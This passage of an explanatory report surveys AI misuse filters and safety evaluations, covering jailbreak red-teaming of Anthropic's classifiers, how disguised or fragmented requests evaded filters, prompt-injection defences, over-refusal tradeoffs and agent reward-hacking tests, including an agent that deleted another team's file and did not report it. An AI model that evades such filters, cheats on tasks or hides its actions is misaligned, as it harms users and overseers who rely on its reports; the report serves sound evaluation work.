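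Judge error could explain some or all of the remaining harm. If the true harmful rate is p, and the judge misses a share m of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share w of safe ones, the measured rate is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w.

When very few replies are harmful, the measured unsafe rate is close to the share of safe replies that are wrongly flagged. Dutt and colleagues labelled replies using fixed rules based on signs such as step-by-step instructions and exploit terminology, without human evaluation. Such rules can flag safe replies, because an explanation of how to defend against an attack can contain the same words as instructions for carrying it out. If the rules wrongly flagged 9% of safe replies, the largest model's measured rate of 9% would be consistent with no harmful replies.

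The measured rate could also be too low. The filters and the judge both rely on keywords, so a filter may select harmful replies that don't contain those words, and the judge may then pass them.

The experiment's design also helps produce a floor, because the filter must choose one of the model's own replies. Suppose the filter recognises harm perfectly and each reply to a prompt is harmful with probability p. The filter fails only if all q replies are harmful, which has probability p^q. For p = 0.9, that is 19% with 16 replies and 0.1% with 64. The prompts that still fail with 64 replies would therefore be ones where the model almost always complies or the judge almost always flags the reply.

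A filter in a real product could send a refusal instead. Dutt and colleagues state that any filter with a limited number of queries leaves some harm, but this cannot be true of filters that can refuse, because a filter that refused everything would leave none. Their experiment is better evidence about the limits of picking the best of several replies than about filtering in general.

### What deployed filters have achieved

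Anthropic has tested filters designed for its own products. These filters are classifiers, which it trains on examples that Claude generates from a constitution, a set of written rules for which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the test results do not apply to fraud, self-harm or other hazards.

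Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then tested a lighter version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system needed 23.7% more compute.

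Human attackers did better in a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some help, since an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In a real deployment, Anthropic could have updated them after the first success.

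The programmer Simon Willison criticised the earlier test's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on only some of the ten questions would also reveal a worrying gap. An attacker might need only one answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which addresses two weaknesses similar to those in Glukhov and colleagues' arguments. Attackers had scattered fragments of a request through a longer prompt, or had made the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt.

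The final version adds a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

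| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the earlier 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation when it guards Claude Opus 4. At a million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would block 500 queries daily, most of them presumably harmless.

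The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, which is weak evidence for ranking it. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, which makes the systems harder to compare.

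Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid testers had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does the testing.

A filter can also make a successful attack less useful, because disguising a request to get past it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had fooled the older classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who got past the filter might therefore receive wrong instructions, although a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

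These results are consistent with the theorem of Ball and colleagues, which concerns the worst possible model and a filter with no access to that model's internals. Anthropic tested models it had trained itself, and the probe reads their activations, so the probe falls outside the theorem's assumptions. An organisation that filters someone else's model through an API usually cannot add such a probe.

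### When two layers multiply

Operators often stack safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of harmful exchanges, and either can block an exchange on its own. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful exchanges. If they miss exactly the same exchanges, the combined miss rate stays at 5%.

The combined miss rate of two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed exchanges that the second filter also misses. If each filter misses 5% on its own, but the second misses 40% of the exchanges that the first missed, the combined rate is 2%, eight times the 0.25% expected if the filters were independent.

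In 2026, Ball and colleagues measured how often a second check passes an attempt that the first check has passed. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, then to a Mistral model fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, and checked the replies with Llama Guard again. The filter passed 34% of the prompts and 67% of the replies to those prompts. About 23% of the attempts therefore got through both checks, though some of those replies may have been harmless. If the second check had been as strict as the first and independent of it, the expected figure would have been 12%.

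Layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different inputs. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did.

The miss rate also depends on how the operator connects the layers. In a cascade, the second filter checks only what the first one flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if either filter misses it. If two independent filters each miss 5% of harmful exchanges, the cascade misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, which is worse than either filter alone. Developers use cascades to save computation and compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. In Anthropic's production test, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while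 the system refused only 0.05%.

Filters that seem to fail independently on a fixed set of prompts may fail together under attack, because an attacker searches for inputs that get past all of them. For example, disguising both the request and the answer can defeat both an input filter and an output filter.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model can't output information that it never learned and can't work out. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists filtering training data among five current safeguards against misuse. Data filtering is especially relevant to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's input and output filters. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese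 company Moonshot, did not block work on cyberattacks.

Specialised facts are probably easier to remove than hacking ability, which draws heavily on general programming skill that developers want to keep. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results, so filtering protects a model that works alone better than one with web access. These results come from tests on fairly small models and do not guarantee safety.

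### Guarantees for narrower systems

Firm guarantees are possible for systems that do less. In the simplest design, the model chooses from a list of approved replies. Staff can read every reply before launch, and ordinary code can ensure that users never receive anything else. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates with blanks, such as a meeting request with spaces for the sender, date and topic. The guarantee then covers only the fixed wording, so the blanks need separate checks.

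Restricting a model to a list of approved replies does not guarantee that it picks the right one. A bank's assistant could tell a customer that a card is blocked when it is not. The list also does not completely prevent leaks. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even with only two permitted replies, a user could tell the model to use one for 0 and the other for 1, and then extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 exchanges. An operator can prevent this by restricting the prompts to a list too, but a table of stored answers would then do the same job without a language model.

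Restricting tool permissions sacrifices less of a model's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues adapt a long-established computer security method that assigns a trust level to every user, model, tool and file. A tool follows instructions only from sources at its own level or higher, and a model may not receive material from a lower level. Suppose an employee's assistant can make payments, and a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions. A separate, low-trust model reads the email and passes on only an approved template, so the stranger's text never reaches the assistant.

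If the code is correct and the operator has set the levels properly, this design guarantees that untrusted text cannot trigger a protected action, whatever the models output. The models can still write anything, so the guarantee doesn't cover the content of their replies. The design also doesn't protect against a trusted employee who asks for something harmful. Its main drawback is that the assistant can no longer read and act on arbitrary documents by itself.

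A certified defence is a filter with a mathematical proof that it withstands a defined class of attacks. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider attackers who append tokens to a harmful prompt to confuse the filter. Their method, erase-and-check, checks the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time and checks each shortened version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the first 21 versions checked is the original prompt, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original.

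This guarantee does not cover rewording, or harmful prompts that the filter would have missed anyway. Checking shortened versions also increases over-refusal, because a harmless prompt gets blocked if any of them looks harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Docker process?" becomes "How do I kill a" after a few deletions.

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a broader guarantee, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2020, for classifiers that may decline to answer. The classifier considers every rule in a fixed family that fits the training examples, and declines to answer if any two of these rules disagree about a new input. If the true rule belongs to the family and fits the examples, it is one of the rules considered, so any answer they all agree on must be correct. This holds even if an attacker designed the input.

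With enough training examples, such a classifier rarely abstains on inputs like those it trained on, but it may abstain often on unfamiliar ones. That could suit a system that sorts a company's invoices. A general-purpose model, however, constantly receives unfamiliar prompts, and nobody knows of a manageable family of rules that contains the true boundary between harmful and harmless text.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The best argument for this approach is that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program could check the work of a far more capable system.

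A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model and specification it uses. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Ball and colleagues object to a related proposal by Bengio and colleagues, in which a trustworthy "Scientist AI" without goals of its own would check the actions of other systems. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the checker has to be just as intelligent. This objection is weaker when the untrusted system must supply a proof, because the checker can then be simple. But a proof requires a precise statement of what would count as harm. Engineers can write one for a circuit or an encryption program, but nobody has written an adequate one for a chatbot that discusses medicine, law and grief.

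## Scores on fixed test sets and how far current models differ

Nobody has proved a general-purpose chatbot safe, so developers and buyers rely on measurements. The simplest kind uses a fixed test set, a list of prompts that testers write in advance and give to every model unchanged.

For years, few models were evaluated on the same safety tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Most comparisons between companies therefore come from outside groups, each of which chooses its own prompts, policy and judge.

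### HELM Safety and plain requests

Stanford researchers released HELM Safety in November 2024 to compare models on the same tests. They first tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and the results have since grown to include 81 models. One of the benchmarks, HarmBench, consists of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Another, XSTest, mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, so it can detect refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe answers.

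The HarmBench and XSTest parts of HELM Safety are now saturated, according to the pages *HarmBench* and *XSTest* in Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue of benchmarks. This means the better models all score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. HELM Safety puts each HarmBench request to the model directly, so a high score shows that a model refuses when someone asks plainly. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge, so HarmBench scores from the two sources can measure different things.

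Models differ more on tests that they can't pass just by refusing. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares five models on several standard benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had the highest average safe rate, 91.59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. Most of the five did well on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on BBQ, a test of social bias.

### Grades relative to a reference

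AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with twelve hazard categories, reports grades instead of percentages. Besides the 12,000 hidden prompts of the official test, there are 12,000 public ones for practice. A developer can tune a model on the practice set but cannot train it on the official questions. Ghosh and colleagues define four of the five grades by comparing a model's share of violating responses with that of a reference system. If the reference system broke the policy on 2% of prompts, the grades would work out as follows:

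| Grade | Rule | Violating responses if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference | above 6% |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times | below 1% |
| Excellent | fixed limit | below 0.1% |

Under these rules, one "Good" model can have almost three times as many violations as another. An unchanged model could also drop a grade if MLCommons adopted a safer reference system. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, which allows at most 11 violating responses on 12,000 prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand would be expected to exceed that limit, with about 12 false flags, even if every reply were safe.

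In the first published results, from December 2024, no system earned "Excellent". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the few graded "Very Good", GPT-4o got "Good", and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, got "Poor". Those models are two years old, so the grades are weak evidence about today's products.

AILuminate's safety test covers only harm that comes directly from the text of a single reply, so it leaves out hazards that need a longer context, including bias. MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which measures how much a system's performance falls under attack, but MLCommons does not name the models tested.

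### Weighing refusals against useful answers

Unlike AILuminate's grade, the Safety Index, which a benchmarking firm launched on 1 December 2026, counts refusals of harmless questions against a model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a combination of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and one of the firm's own, which tests whether a model still refuses when common adversarial techniques are used.

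FORTRESS covers national security and public safety, and pairs each harmful prompt with a benign version. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* concentrates on over-refusal, and describes one set of sensitive but benign prompts that a model should answer and another set of toxic prompts that it should refuse. A crude check for refusal phrases grades the responses in the small public sample.

The index takes the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, and averages them with more weight on the refusals. The choice of weight can decide which model wins. *FORTRESS* (2025) reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model, both out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. Subtracting each score from 100 and taking an ordinary weighted average gives the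 following totals, which are illustrations and not index scores:

| Weight on safety : usefulness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | A program that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 50 |
| 2 : 1 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 : 1 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 75 |

The two models swap ranks when safety counts about 2.2 times as much as usefulness. Neither order is wrong, because a tutoring service for children and a security company would reasonably choose different weights. Both would learn more from the two separate scores than from the total. When safety counts three times as much as usefulness, the program that refuses everything also beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose risk score of 66.29 and over-refusal score of 1.4 give it a total of about 50.

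NVIDIA and Microsoft helped to develop the list of business risks that accompanies the index, and 24 other organisations supported it, including CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and MITRE. Their involvement makes the list more likely to cover what large customers worry about. Some partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and AI21, also make models, so they have an interest in how buyers define safety.

The index currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its subjects include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they don't measure how safely a model handles the omitted subjects.

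Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' own services and ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. The comparison between closed and open-weight models is fair for that purpose, but it does not show which developer trained the safer model, because part of a closed model's score may come from a filter that its maker runs around it.

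A company that hosts an open-weight model behind its own filters could see a lower unsafe response rate than the one in the index, but the filtered system could also refuse some harmless requests. A company that uses a closed model through another firm's cloud should check whether the service includes the model maker's filters.

### How much depends on the subject

An older study, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), shows how strongly the choice of topics affects a model's average score. Contreras tested commercial models in May and June 2025 with software from the startup Aymara, which generated 25 prompts from each of ten written policies. Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the model used to judge responses had applied the policy to them inconsistently. On a sample of 226 responses, the judge model's ratings matched a human rater's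 93% of the time.

The models' average safety scores ran from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 down to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The averages for the ten subjects were further apart:

| Subject | Average share of safe responses | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
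| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Even Command R, the lowest-ranked model, gave safe responses to 90.9% of the misinformation prompts. Claude Haiku 3.5 did best on the privacy prompts, but gave safe responses to only 45.5% of them.

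The low privacy scores partly reflect a strict policy that forbids writing anything falsely attributed to a real person. Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard imitations of public figures as satire or creative writing. A newspaper might agree with them, but a bank probably would not. If Contreras had left out privacy and professional advice, as the new Safety Index largely does, most models' averages would have risen considerably, and the rest would have risen less or stayed about the same.

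The ranking also depends on how one combines the subject scores. Grok 3 ranked thirteenth by average score but would rank joint second by worst subject score. It scored 40.9% on its worst subject, while the models ranked second to sixth by average, from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI, each scored 31.8% on theirs.

Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models. The test did not account for all the models facing the same subjects, so the large differences between subjects counted as noise. The subject accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores and the model for about 15%, as calculated from the published statistics. Once the subjects' share is removed, a difference between two models is significant at about 21 points, compared with about 41 before. The 34-point gap between first and last place then looks real, but the first thirteen places span only 17.5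 points, so their order could be due to chance.

### High scores and help with violence

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. About 75% of the responses contained actionable help. This seems to conflict with results on standard benchmarks, where many leading models of the time refused well over 80% of harmful requests.

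They can both be true partly because benchmark prompts usually state the harmful purpose and the request together. In a conversation, someone can reveal anger in one message and ask for a map or facts about rifles in a later one. The later question is innocent by itself, and a model that responds to it without using the earlier message will answer. A single-turn test such as AILuminate cannot detect this failure.

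The two kinds of test also count different things. "Actionable help" can include information that a model could give a stranger without breaking any written policy, such as the address of a public building. Whether such an answer is unsafe depends on what the user has already said, so a judge who sees the whole conversation can reach a different verdict from one who sees only the last exchange.

Averaging can also hide a high failure rate in one category. Suppose a benchmark has twelve equally sized categories, and a model responds unsafely to 75% of the prompts in one category and none in the others. Its overall unsafe response rate is 0.75 / 12 = 6.25%, so its overall safety score is nearly 94%.

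The 75% figure averages results from ten products, which may have differed greatly, and it comes from one kind of scenario that the testers chose because it was alarming. It does not estimate how often chatbots help people plan violence in general. But it is good evidence that high average safety scores on plain requests do not carry over to long conversations with troubled users.

### When the model acts

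Models increasingly work as agents, using tools to edit files, send messages or run programs. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model ought to refuse and selected 735, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of fifteen open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Judge models then decided whether the model had helped with the request in each run.

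On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. The lowest rate was 3.6%, for Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, followed by 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The highest was 44.2%, for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The models complied more often with requests for help with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), so the mix of subjects affects scores for agents too. Because the requests came from real users, they probably resemble actual misuse better than prompts written by contractors do. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models in this way.

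Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with using a tool, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. This does not prove that making a model write first would prevent harm, since a model inclined to comply may simply start work sooner. Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases the model took an action before finally refusing. A judge who read only the final message would mark such a run as safe. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but not for an agent, which could have already done something like send an email before it refused.

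Agents can also do harm when the user asks for nothing wrong. The testing company Gray Swan measures one such failure, reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to satisfy a task's scoring without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

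The test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The twenty models differ enormously:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
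| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

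A test scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers some way to cheat, and many everyday tasks offer none, so the percentages do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats on one ordinary job in 125. Operators can still expect reward hacking to depend less on malicious users than unsafe answers do, so it may be the larger risk in an office where nobody asks for anything harmful.

Two models of the same generation can also behave differently. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, according to test reports dated less than a week apart. Hydrogen also scored 17.0% on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% on a test of dark patterns (manipulative tactics).

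### Where the rankings agree and clash

Expressed as failure rates, the main results are these:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Models or products | Range | Date of testing or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | A reply breaks one of ten policies | 20 | 13.8% to 47.6% | May to June 2025 |
| CNN and Center for Countering Digital Hate | A reply gives actionable help with violence | 10 | about 75% on average | November to December 2025 |
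| Arena | An agent helps with a harmful request | 15, all open-weight | 3.6% to 44.2% | December 2026 |
| Gray Swan | An agent cheats on an ordinary task | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% | December 2026 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because their prompts and definitions of failure differ, so the table doesn't show whether models became safer or less safe between 2025 and 2026. Within a row, though, models differ widely. In Arena's test, the worst model complied about twelve times as often as the best.

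The rankings agree most closely when models are grouped by company. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five of the first six places in Contreras' study and all of the first seven in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose name is easily confused with that of the newer index, grades companies on areas such as governance, published information and current harms. It gives Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These grades are weak evidence about any one model because they also cover what a company discloses and how it plans for future risks.

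Tests that measure different behaviour rank the models differently. The security company F5 publishes a score for resistance to common jailbreaks and to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31 out of 100, ahead of every OpenAI model, but it cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Claude Opus 5 ranks slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 in F5's list, but it cheated more than three times as often. Even within Gray Swan's tests, Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions, according to Faisal, but trailed OpenAI's on reward hacking.

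These results need not contradict each other. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In a reward-hacking test, the request is harmless, and the model has to do the work honestly even though a shortcut is available. Developers can train one of these behaviours without improving the other. F5's top ten also lie within nine points of each other, so small differences in method could change much of that ranking.

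### Whether the scores measure safety or ability

A model can also earn a better safety score by becoming more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety, hence the paper's title.

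The correlation is unsurprising for a test like TruthfulQA, since a model that knows more gets more facts right. Users still benefit from fewer false answers, but the score adds little to a capability ranking, and it could rise while a model remained just as willing to help with fraud. Scores on other tests in the analysis did not rise with capability. Safety scores fell on tests of dangerous knowledge, because more capable models know more that an attacker could use.

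Later results suggest that tests of refusal mostly belong with the exceptions. In Contreras' study, smaller and cheaper models did about as well as larger ones from the same company:

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT 4.1 Nano, 85.3% | GPT 4.1, 85.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 75.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small, 70.3% | Mistral Large 2, 69.7% |
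| Amazon | Nova Lite, 78.8% | Nova Pro, 77.4% |

All four differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Amazon's largest model, Nova Premier, did better, at 85.6%, but by less than the 21 points needed for significance. The differences between companies were larger than those between model sizes, so how a company trains its models probably matters more here than how capable they are. F5's ranking shows the same pattern for newer models, with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, above the far more expensive Claude Fable 5.1.

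Safety and capability can conflict. Stanford HAI reports recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and the 2025 FORTRESS results show that low risk can come with more refusals of harmless requests.

Newer models engage in reward hacking less often than older ones from the same company, but the reason is unclear. The rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 family. More capable agents may need fewer shortcuts because they can finish the task properly, or the companies may have trained specifically against cheating. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to compare equally capable models that were trained differently, or give the same model increasingly difficult tasks and see whether the cheating returned.

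## Tests by attackers who adapt

A fixed test set gives a model one chance to refuse each request, but a determined attacker rarely stops at the first refusal. They reword the request, build up to it over several messages, or borrow a trick that worked on another model. Such attacks are called adaptive because they change in response to what the model does. Testers can measure how well they work by the share of attempts that produce an unsafe response (the attack success rate), or by the time or money an attacker needs before the first success.

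### The resilience gap

MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark runs the same safety test on a model twice, first with ordinary prompts and then with a standard suite of attacks applied. The same judge marks both sets of replies, and the difference between the two scores is called the resilience gap. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them dropped to a lower grade. Five systems that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average, but their baseline came from a different test.

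A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. If one model's score falls from 70% to 65% and another's from 98% to 88%, the first has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe replies both before and after the attack. A buyer needs the score under attack as well as the gap. The suite is fixed in advance, so nobody adjusts an attack after seeing a reply. A developer could block these attacks and leave the model just as vulnerable to new ones, and a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often than the suite does.

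### One message or several

Cisco, which sells security products, let its attackers respond to the model. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could change approach from one message to the next. The success rate of single prompts ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, depending on the model, and that of multi-turn attacks from 7.89% to 88.30%. These nine models include the extremes:

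| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
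| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Single-prompt results alone can mislead a buyer. Claude Opus 4.5 was about sixteen times as resistant as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but the two did about equally well in the multi-turn test, where Nova's three-point lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also did very well on single prompts, but its failure rate rose ninefold in the multi-turn test.

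Oddly, Amazon's models were harder to attack in conversation than with single prompts, and Conley and Chang do not explain why. This is possibly because the two tests differ in more than the number of messages. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn attacks did well on subjects such as murder and getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. A model with lax rules about profanity could fail many single prompts and still resist multi-turn attacks about murder. Cisco would have to test the same requests both ways to isolate the effect of conversation.

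The clearest comparison in the study is between the two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast. With reasoning on, so that the model works through a problem before replying, the attack success rate was 44.83 percentage points lower in multi-turn tests and about ten points lower in single-turn tests. Operators often switch reasoning off to get faster and cheaper replies, but with it off, the model failed about twice as often in multi-turn conversations. This is one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others, but the result is a good reason for operators to test the exact setting they will deploy.

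Cisco also sorted the attacks into five strategies. Averaged over all the models, the rates for the strategies differed by only about ten percentage points, from 20.04% to 29.89%, with role-play the highest. Within each strategy, the best and worst models were 80 to 89 points apart, so an attacker's choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. The results for single subjects can't be used to rank models, because most are based on five attacks per model.

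The absolute rates do not estimate how often attacks work in general, because Cisco chose some prompts for their high success rates. Conley and Chang also give no error rate for the labels that decided whether an attack had succeeded. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a deployed product would have, and these can lower the rate considerably, as Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 show. Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need added protection, but the finding that models rank differently in the two tests does not depend on it. Cisco advises reviewing a model by hand before deployment if its two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models.

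### Break rates in public contests

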